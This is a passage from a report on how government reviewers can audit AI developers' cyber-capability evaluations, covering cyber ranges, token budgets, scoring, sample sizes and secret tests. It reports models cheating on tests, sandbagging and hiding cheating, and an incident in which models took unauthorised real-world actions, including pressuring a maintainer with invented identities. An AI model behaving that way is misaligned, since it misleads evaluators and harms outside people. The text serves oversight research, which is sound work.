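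All such checks can raise false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that an honest provider may run the right model with different settings, such as more randomness, and so produce different answers. A dishonest provider may be hard to catch if it replaces only a small share of its answers. If it sent 5% of requests to another model at random, 50 queries would have a 92% chance of reaching that model at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but the reviewer would still have to recognise which answers came from it.

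A developer that knew which questions to expect could send them to the approved model. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), the auditor therefore keeps the material needed for the check secret and looks only at outputs that ordinary users can see. The government should also use accounts that the developer can't identify as the government's. Hardware attestation would give stronger proof, because a chip would sign a record of which files it had loaded, using a key that the developer couldn't copy. However, no developer could offer this across all its servers in time for Model M.

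Within the 30 days, Model M's reviewers could record the hash and settings and collect a few hundred reference answers on the first day of testing. They could compare the hash and settings again on release day, then repeat the questions every week from ordinary customer accounts. They would also need an account at a security firm, because ordinary accounts would not reveal whether the developer had quietly loosened a filter for such firms.

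## Checking the developer's capability tests

If Model M's developer hands over the records of its ten cyber-range attempts and a version of the model without safeguards, the reviewers can check the claim that Model M can't break into a well-defended network. They should start by asking whether the tasks on the range resemble the attacks they fear, because more runs can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. They can then check whether the developer gave the model its best chance to succeed, scored the attempts correctly, made enough of them, and drew a conclusion that follows from the results.

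### Does the test resemble the attack?

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model exploits a weakness to find a hidden string of characters called the flag. They are cheap to run and easy to score, but each one covers only a small part of a break-in. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that carry out authorised attacks, concludes that success on single steps does not reliably predict success in a complete attack. A real attacker has to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones, use one machine to reach the next, and cope with active defences.

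Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If any failure ends the attack, the model completes about 35% of its attacks (0.9¹⁰). If it can try each step twice, it completes about 90%. So even with the success rate for every step, a reviewer would still need to know whether a failed step alerts the defenders.

A cyber range is closer to a real attack than a puzzle is, but it can still leave out important steps. To check for this, the reviewers can list the steps of an attack they fear and mark which ones the range covers. For example, a ransomware gang attacking a hospital might buy a stolen password, log in, take over an administrator's account, destroy the backups and encrypt the files. If Model M had to start without a password and spent all ten attempts looking for a way in, the test measured a step that the gang can skip for a small payment and didn't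 show whether the model could carry out the later ones.

A range can also be too hard to be informative, but partial scores help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI divides one of its ranges into 32 steps and records how many a model completes. Model M's failure would be fairly reassuring if it got stuck at the second step every time, but less so if it reached the thirtieth step in most attempts, because a person with modest skill might be able to complete the remaining steps.

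If the developer's tests don't cover the attack that reviewers are worried about, the reviewers need a different test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria rather than just confirm the ones a company has chosen.

### Did the model get its best chance?

Testers usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular reported the results of raising this limit. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a safety threshold.

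McFadyen and colleagues later analysed the runs of ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, with five runs per puzzle. All ten models were still improving when the runs stopped at 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that work a person could do in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work millions, and a week's work billions. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

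When a test stops at a token limit while scores are still rising, its result is only a lower bound on what the same runs would have achieved with a higher limit. A run that has succeeded stays a success, so the share of successful runs can't fall as the runs use more tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also calculate how fast a score is still rising at the token limit. They subtract the score at half the limit from the score at the full limit and divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30). This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scored 20% at 25 million tokens and 26% at 50 million, the gain would be about 20 points per tenfold increase. They count anything below 1 point as roughly level.

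Model M's curve is flat at zero, which proves very little about what the model can do. No model that UK AISI tested could complete its 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have produced a flat line at zero for every model, including those that could finish the range with more. If Model M completed more steps with a larger budget, the reviewers would know that the token limit had lowered its score.

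Giving a model more tokens doesn't always help it solve more tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several government institutes, tested two open models on hacking puzzles. One of them ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of competition puzzles. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, because the model kept repeating unproductive actions. If eight of Model M's ten attempts ended at the token limit, the reviewers would have good reason to rerun some of them with a much higher limit, but they shouldn't assume that Model M would then succeed.

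Test results also depend on the tools a model has, partly because tools affect how many tokens it needs. When the testers in the joint exercise removed a tool for running Python programs, the models usually managed without it, but on one set of puzzles one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. With a tighter token limit, many of those attempts might have failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%.

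A fair test also lets the model learn from its mistakes. In a difficult general-knowledge exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit new answers after a wrong one. This added about 9 points to the score when the models didn't know whether they had been right, and about 25 points when they did. The researchers did not make this comparison on cyber tasks. But an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so a test that allows only one answer, with no feedback, is harder than a real attack.

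How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attackers. Stelling and colleagues scored companies partly on whether they justified their elicitation as a match for what likely attackers could do. One company scored 75% on this point because its policy tied its effort to attackers' resources, though it did not specify those resources. Cost rarely justifies a small budget. UK AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. If the feared attacker is a criminal group that can spend $10,000, a developer that stopped Model M after $5 per attempt has not tested what that group could do with the model.

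### Did the developer score the attempts correctly?

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

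METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, that Sol's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. That judgement may be reasonable, but the time-horizon test no longer supports it, so a reviewer who reads such a conclusion should examine the other evidence.

Cheating is especially hard to score in a cyber test because it may involve real hacking. Suppose Model M ignored the simulated network and stole the answer from the software running the test. It would have failed the assigned task but also broken into a system that nobody told it to attack. A developer that recorded only "failed" would omit the most important result. The developer should record such attempts in a separate category and describe what the model did.

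In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues audited 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles. When given no instructions about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, but only two without cheating. Most cheating consisted of looking up published solutions or searching the test computer for the flag.

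The same experiment shows that the honest score can understate a model's true ability. With no warning against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles but solved only 8 of them honestly. When the researchers told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it honestly solved 20, so it had cheated on puzzles it could do. A reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model is should therefore close the shortcut and run the test again instead of only subtracting the passes gained by cheating.

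Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor check. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

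Reviewers have to look at what the model actually did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving several AI models the intended solution, having them search the logs, and having people check what they flag. CAISI also limits internet access during cyber tests to software packages and approved websites. It suggests adding scoring checks that the model doesn't know about, which can catch faults in the scoring. For example, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test in which an empty submission could earn full marks.

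Most of these errors make a model look too capable. Model M scored zero, so reviewers should worry more about errors that make it look less capable. Kirgis and colleagues list several, including refusals that testers score as failures, tools that don't work, and graders that reject correct answers. In one case a scoring fault led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A configuration mistake also created the impossible task on which GPT-5.6 Sol set off UK AISI's security alert. The simplest protection is to have a skilled person, or a program with the known solution, complete the range first. If the known solution fails too, Model M's ten failures show only that the range is broken.

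### Leaked answers and tests that have become too easy

A model can also do well because it has seen the answers, which researchers call *contamination*. This can happen during training, if the puzzles or their solutions were in the training data, or during the test, if the model can look them up. CAISI found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes models that wrote out an entire attack, including the target's replies and the correct flag, without contacting the target.

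One way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare scores on old and new puzzles. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which AI agents solved 14.4% of a widely used set of old puzzles but 6.3% of those in live competitions. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the new puzzles may also have been harder. Letting an agent search the web raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

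Another approach is to compare dates. *PentestEval* (2025), a test built on 291 software flaws, compared the date each public flaw was disclosed with the date each model's training data ended. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of the flaws were either too recent to be in its training data or had never appeared in the main public catalogue. This makes it less likely that memory explains the results, but nobody outside the developer can check what was in the training data. New puzzles written for the test are safer if the tester keeps them secret.

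Contamination raises scores, so it can't explain Model M's ten failures, but it can distort comparisons between models. A developer might argue that its new model is safe because it scores 40%, the same as an older model that has caused no trouble. If the older model had memorised a third of its answers and the new one had memorised none, the new model would be more skilled despite the equal scores.

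Comparisons between models also become unreliable when a test is too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's hard competition puzzles, so even a much stronger model could have scored at most 3.3 points higher. UK AISI's own collection of narrow cyber tasks has the same problem. Its longest tasks would take a person up to 12 hours, and the newest models solve them almost every time, so the collection can't show at what length those models would start to fail. A high score on such a test can still show that a model has a skill, but it can't rule out greater skill, and two models with nearly perfect scores may differ widely in ability.

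A government also needs to check a developer's claim that a test has become too easy. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic declared Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every puzzle, without checking the transcripts for cheating.

### Are there enough attempts?

Let p be the chance that Model M succeeds in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 25.9%. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

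The 25.9% bound means that a model with a higher success rate would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time, not that Model M probably succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. The developer would need 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of straight failures gives an approximate bound.

| Straight failures | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 tries, at the bound | Chance in 100 tries, at the bound |
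|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | About 40% | About 99% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About 10% | About 63% |

More attempts are affordable. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If Model M's attempts took as long and cost as much, 59 of them would cost about $25,000, and ten copies working in parallel would finish in 11 days. 299 attempts would cost about $128,000, and 30 copies would finish in about 18 days. Both would fit into the 30 days before release if the reviewers started immediately.

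All these figures depend on the attempts being independent and having the same chance of success. A fault that affects every attempt breaks this assumption. If the range gave Model M a faulty password-cracking program, running the test 299 times would repeat the same mistake. The bound also applies only to the network in the test, because ten failures on one network don't show how much the success rate varies between networks.

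Spreading the attempts over several networks helps, but attempts on the same network tend to have similar results. Together, the attempts are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number on each network, and ρ measures how similar the results on one network are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, 60 attempts, with five on each of 12 networks and a ρ of 0.5, are equivalent to about 20 independent attempts. If all 60 fail, the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 14%, compared with just under 5% if the attempts were independent.

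In the joint government exercise, going from five attempts per task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in average scores across whole sets of puzzles, one of which had 79 tasks. A developer might cite this result to defend a small sample, but it doesn't show that ten attempts can detect a rare success on a single range. Each of the two models tested also had mixed results on about half of those 79 tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing them in others, which is a reason for caution about small samples.

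Small samples are just as weak for comparing models. Suppose that on an easier range, an older model already on sale succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Model M succeeded in 6 of 10. That would be too little evidence to conclude that the danger had doubled. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older model and from about 26% to 88% for Model M. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

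The developer also can't use these numbers to claim that the models are equally dangerous, because the numbers are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. The developer would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

### Was the model trying?

Low scores are reassuring only if neither the developer nor the model deliberately kept them low, which is known as sandbagging. A developer could do this by giving the model weak tools, stopping the runs early or choosing an unsuitable cyber range (the simulated network used for the test). Reviewers can detect much of this by repeating the test with their own set-up. Sandbagging by the model is harder to detect, because the model may also hold back in the reviewers' tests.

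There is some evidence that models can reason about deliberately underperforming on tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI model, o3, that wrote in its reasoning that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In one case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed because OpenAI instructed it to. Neither example shows a model choosing on its own to hide hacking skills from a safety test.

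To behave differently in a test, a model would first have to recognise that it was in one, and recent models sometimes can. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness", meaning a grasp of its own circumstances, and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might give up, look for shortcuts or behave more carefully than usual. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

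Several checks reduce the doubt about Model M:

- The reviewers can fine-tune it on solved examples of similar attacks. A sudden jump in its score, larger than a few examples could plausibly teach, would suggest that it had been holding back. A model could in principle go on hiding its skills despite the training.
- They can make the range look more like a working company, with ordinary files, users and mistakes. They can't be sure that they have removed every clue.
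- They can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. A careful sandbagger would avoid such patterns.
- They can compare the test with what employees have seen. If Model M broke into a well-defended system during the developer's internal work, its ten failures on the range need an explanation. This works only for skills that the model has had some reason to use.

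Other checks help much less. More attempts reduce the role of chance, but a model that sandbags can do so 299 times in a row. A larger budget gives the model more time, but it may not use it. Asking the model whether it sandbagged is no better than asking it whether it cheated. Its written reasoning can reveal a plan to hold back but can't rule one out. Some doubt will remain after a reviewer has done all the useful checks, and the developer should state it in the safety case. If Model M is close to a threshold, the developer could treat it as having crossed that threshold.

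### Does the conclusion follow?

Even a perfect test supports only a limited claim. Model M's developer could truthfully write that the model failed all ten attempts on one network with a given set of tools and budget, and that its success rate there is probably below 26%. But the developer concluded that Model M cannot break into well-defended networks, and used this to justify releasing it to everyone. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence in several ways. For example, it assumes that nobody will help the model when it gets stuck.

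The reviewers can apply the definition of sufficiency by asking how often a dangerous Model M would have produced the same result. They first have to decide which success rate would be dangerous, and that depends partly on what an attack costs. Irregular recommends calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $429 per attempt, a model that succeeded 5% of the time would cost an attacker about $8,600 per break-in. Many ransomware gangs could earn that back from one victim, so a 5% success rate may well be dangerous.

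A model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. If a reviewer initially thought there was a 20% chance that Model M had this success rate and an 80% chance that it would always fail, ten failures would lower the first probability only to about 13%, and 59 failures would lower it to about 1%. These figures assume that the test was otherwise sound, so a reviewer who doubts the range or the elicitation should lower the probability by less.

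On this evidence, the reviewers should judge the assessment of Model M insufficient. They have not shown that the model is dangerous, and the developer may be able to fix the assessment before the release date. Any one of the following findings should generally lead to the same judgment, unless other evidence supplies what is missing.

| Finding | What could repair it |
|---|---|
| No test covers an attack that the developer's own risk assessment treats as serious | A test of that attack, or a case for release that doesn't depend on the missing result |
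| The model refused during the test, or nobody can show that its refusals were off | New runs with a version that doesn't refuse |
| The model had fewer tools or a smaller budget than the feared attacker would have | New runs that match the attacker |
| Scores were still rising at the token limit, or most failed attempts ended there | Much longer runs; until then, the developer must present the score as a minimum |
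| No person or program has shown that the test is solvable | A working reference solution |
| Nobody has checked the logs for cheating, refusals and technical faults | A review of every attempt that affects the conclusion |
| The conclusion changes with the way the developer counts cheating | New runs with the shortcuts closed |
| The developer changed the definition of success after seeing results, or discarded attempts without a good reason | A new score that uses the original definition and includes every valid attempt |
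| The upper bound on the success rate is higher than the reviewers can accept, given how often attackers could try | More independent attempts, on several networks |
| The developer calls the model no more dangerous than an older one on the basis of a few attempts, leaked puzzles or nearly perfect scores | Enough attempts with both models on new, harder tasks |
| The model has done something in internal use that it failed to do in the test | An explanation that the reviewers can check, followed by a new test |
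| There are specific signs that the model held back | Fine-tuning and a more realistic test; if doubt remains, safeguards that assume the higher capability |

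## Running the government's own cyber tests

Most of the repairs to Model M's assessment require new test runs. The quickest solution is often for the developer to run them and hand over the logs. A government should run its own tests if its decision depends on a result it has good reason to doubt, if it fears an attack the developer has never tested, or if it knows how a hostile state attacks and can't tell the developer.

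A government capability test sometimes adds little. OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical, so a government would learn more from a month attacking the model's safeguards than from a month confirming the rating. But the case for releasing Model M depends partly on what the model can't do, so an independent capability test could change the decision.

### Repeating the test, replacing it or sharing the work

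The easiest option is to repeat the developer's test. Suppose the developer reported that Model M failed all ten attempts on a range, but it succeeded in six of ten when the government repeated the test on the same range with the same tools and budget. If the true success rate were the same both times, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time. The reviewers would have good reason to ask whether the developer discarded runs, tested a different version or made a mistake. However, a repeat would still have any flaws in the original test's design.

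A new test can cover attacks that the developer left out, and the developer can't have trained the model to do well or badly on it. However, a good test takes months to build, and its result depends heavily on the choice of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, when attacking real software and hardware, succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 39% of hard ones and none at the highest level of difficulty. On UK AISI's hardest simulated network, the same model succeeded in every run it finished. A government that had seen only the first result would have thought the model much less capable than one that had seen only the second.

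Governments can also share the work. When CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they used a British cyber range, so the US did not have to build its own. But a mistake in a shared range misleads both governments.

The developer's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their model and can quickly spot a faulty set-up, but if they helped with the tests, they would also see them. To keep the real test from them, the reviewers of Model M could let the engineers help on a practice network and then run the real test without them.

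### How a range works: The Last Ones

UK AISI builds most of its ranges around a planned chain of weaknesses in a simulated network. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, represents a company whose internal database holds sensitive data. A model starts with access to the network and has to steal the data. To do this, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from computer to computer and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. The route has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

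The testers connect the model to a program that runs its commands on a computer with standard hacking tools and returns the results. The model reads each result and chooses its next command. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the program condenses the earlier part. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can measure progress in runs that never reach the database.

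In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole range. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Most of the newer model's lead came from its three complete runs. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the complete runs account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average, so a reviewer should ask for the result of every run as well as the average.

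TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of its 10 attempts. Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview had only 10 attempts each, so chance could easily explain the gap between their results.

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview was also still completing more steps as its budget approached the 100-million-token limit, so its result was a minimum.

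Another British range shows why testers need to record where a model gets stuck. Cooling Tower represents industrial control equipment behind an ordinary office network. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the office network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Testers could measure that ability by starting some runs past the point where the model got stuck.

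### A harder range: Zero Energy

UK AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Help Net Security reports that the network has separate systems for office work, administration and research, and that its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that blocks known kinds of attack.

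A model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no passwords for it. Its goal is to take over the research system by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route. This makes the range more realistic, since real companies don't plant routes for attackers, but it also makes failure harder to interpret, because UK AISI couldn't show in advance that the range was solvable. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete path to the goal.

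UK AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026):

| Model | Result | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | No successful run | No successful run |

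Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times in a row, for a lower bound of about 76%. The results therefore can't show which model is more reliable, but the newer one was much faster and cheaper. Both models designed experiments and built their own tools when they hit an unfamiliar obstacle, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

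UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, Engadget reported. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time it was used for testing, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Success rates on the range can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger model, though run times and costs still can. A government that starts building its next range only after models have solved its hardest one will spend months without a good test.

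### What Zero Energy did not measure

UK AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards switched off and no human or AI defenders responding to alarms. The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting computer without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. UK AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. The Astra results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The next version will fix the error and test the two starting positions separately.

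Other conditions made the attack easier. UK AISI had to turn off some of Windows' built-in protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also didn't have to copy any research files or keep control of the network afterwards.

But some conditions may have made the attack harder than a real one. The network was small, with no forgotten old machines to exploit and no employees to trick. The models had no internet access or human help, and UK AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The range also had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on, and it isn't clear whether adding them would help or hinder an attacker.

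These differences don't cancel out, so a reviewer can't turn the test's success rate into a success rate against real companies. Given the security the NCSC commonly finds, Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help. He also expected downloadable models with comparable skills to appear in 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Even if a test finishes too late to affect a release, its results can still be used to warn defenders.

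### Planning the test of Model M

If UK AISI lent the reviewers a corrected version of Zero Energy, and each run took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, one copy of the range could host 46 consecutive runs in 30 days (720 ÷ 15.4). The reviewers would need 59 straight failures to bring the upper bound on Model M's success rate just below 5%. Completing those runs within the 30 days would require two copies of the range and about $9,900 for the model, at $168 per run.

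However, those medians come from another model's successful runs. A successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, but a failing one may continue until the budget runs out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The table below shows roughly what happens if Model M runs at the same speed and price but fails every time.

| Type of run | Length | Runs per copy in 30 days | Copies needed for 59 runs | Model cost of 59 runs |
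|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median success | 15.4 hours | 46 | 2 | $9,900 |
| Failure at 100 million tokens | 21 hours | 34 | 2 | $13,600 |
| Failure at 200 million tokens | 42 hours | 17 | 4 | $27,100 |

The reviewers also can't spend all 30 days on runs. If they need three days to set up and ten to finish reading logs and write their findings, 17 days remain. At 21 hours per run, three copies would complete only 57 of the 59 runs in that time. Four copies would finish them all in about 13 days, leaving four days for faults and interruptions.

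The reviewers may not need all 59 runs. The developer claims that Model M cannot break into a well-defended network, and one genuine success would disprove that. If the model's true success rate were 20%, ten runs would include at least one success 89% of the time. The reviewers should read the logs as each run ends. After a success, they could stop testing that claim and use the remaining time to measure how often Model M succeeds and how much it costs an attacker.

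Before the first run, the government's testers should write down the budget, the definition of success and the rule for stopping. Otherwise they could, for example, keep raising the budget until they got the result they wanted, which the government would criticise in a developer. Raising the budget is legitimate if Model M is still making progress, but the testers should report how many runs used each limit.

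Fees for using the model would be a small part of the total cost. If five engineers earning $150,000 a year spent five months building a range, their pay alone would be about $310,000. The government can spread that cost over many models, but only if it builds the range before Model M arrives and the range stays hard enough to be useful.

### Secret tests

Keeping a test secret reduces the risk of contamination, whether accidental or deliberate. ExecutiveGov reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models using sequestered data, test material that it withholds. Developers also keep some tests private. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an assessment that combined public and private benchmarks with expert judgement.

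The benchmark under the June executive order is classified, which can protect sensitive information as well as the validity of the test. The benchmark may contain attack methods that the NSA doesn't want to reveal, or imitate government networks with real weaknesses. The threshold is also secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and a hostile state could learn which skills worry the US government most.

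Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether anyone has shown that they are solvable, and whether the scoring works. UK AISI's review missed the router error in Zero Energy, but the institute later published the error, so readers can take it into account when they interpret the results. If a classified test had a similar fault, the few people allowed to see the test would have to find it.

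The government could reduce this problem without publishing the tasks. It could run several well-known models through the secret test and publish their scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20%, GPT-6 Astra 90% and Model M 85%, outsiders would have a rough idea of what Model M's score meant. The government could also let security-cleared experts from outside the agency inspect the test, and release tasks once it stopped using them. To show that officials hadn't changed the rules after seeing a result, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the test plan beforehand and the plan itself later.

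A secret test range may not stay secret once the government has used it. Unless the reviewers use a secure facility or enclave, the developer may be able to read every command and reconstruct the network. Replacing the range after each review would be expensive. At the 36 reviews a year in the earlier NSA example, a government that used each range only once would go through six in two months.

### When the test reaches real people

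A realistic cyber test gives a capable model hacking tools and a difficult goal, so a mistake in the set-up can harm people outside the test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test in July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at the leading companies told Johnson that there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes that summer. Nobody has confirmed those numbers, and poor monitoring would make them hard to check.

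UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 government test runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. The institute had deliberately given the models live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. Its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

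Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one connected effort, and later runs picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier run had left online.

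UK AISI had given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from the test environment. It wanted them to be able to download tools and did not expect them to target real people. The institute admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

In some runs, faulty instructions made it appear that the model could reach its goal only by going beyond the intended task. UK AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, although some models also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to complete it. This is a particular concern for ranges like Zero Energy, whose designers don't build in a route to the goal and can't promise that one exists, so a model may spend days looking for another way to reach it.

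UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and the Astra models solved it anyway. But cutting the connection could lower a weaker model's score, because the model can't look up flaws or download programs as real attackers can. The reviewers of Model M can partly make up for this by copying common tools and technical manuals into the range beforehand. They should report any remaining disadvantage as a limit of the test.

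They should also check the environment before they put Model M in it. UK AISI had people and AI models attack its research systems and found a flaw that could have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The attack required five separate steps, and a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150, and the institute has since fixed the flaw.

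### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover five phases, from preparation to reporting. They are written for AI developers, but a government laboratory that runs the same kind of test needs them just as much. The table gives some of the main recommendations and shows how the reviewers could apply them to Model M.

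| Phase | What the agencies recommend | What it could mean for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical limits into the test environment, and attack them before relying on them | No connection to the internet; a check that the instructions are correct |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, including hidden communication between AI agents | Separate copies of the range with no shared accounts or storage; live alerts |
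| Respond | Shut down unwanted behaviour under a policy written in advance | A named official on duty day and night who can stop every run |
| Recover | Confirm that the problem is contained before the agents resume work | A fresh copy of the range; a search for anything the model left behind |
| Report | Notify the government | Prompt notice to anyone affected and to the developer; a record in the findings |

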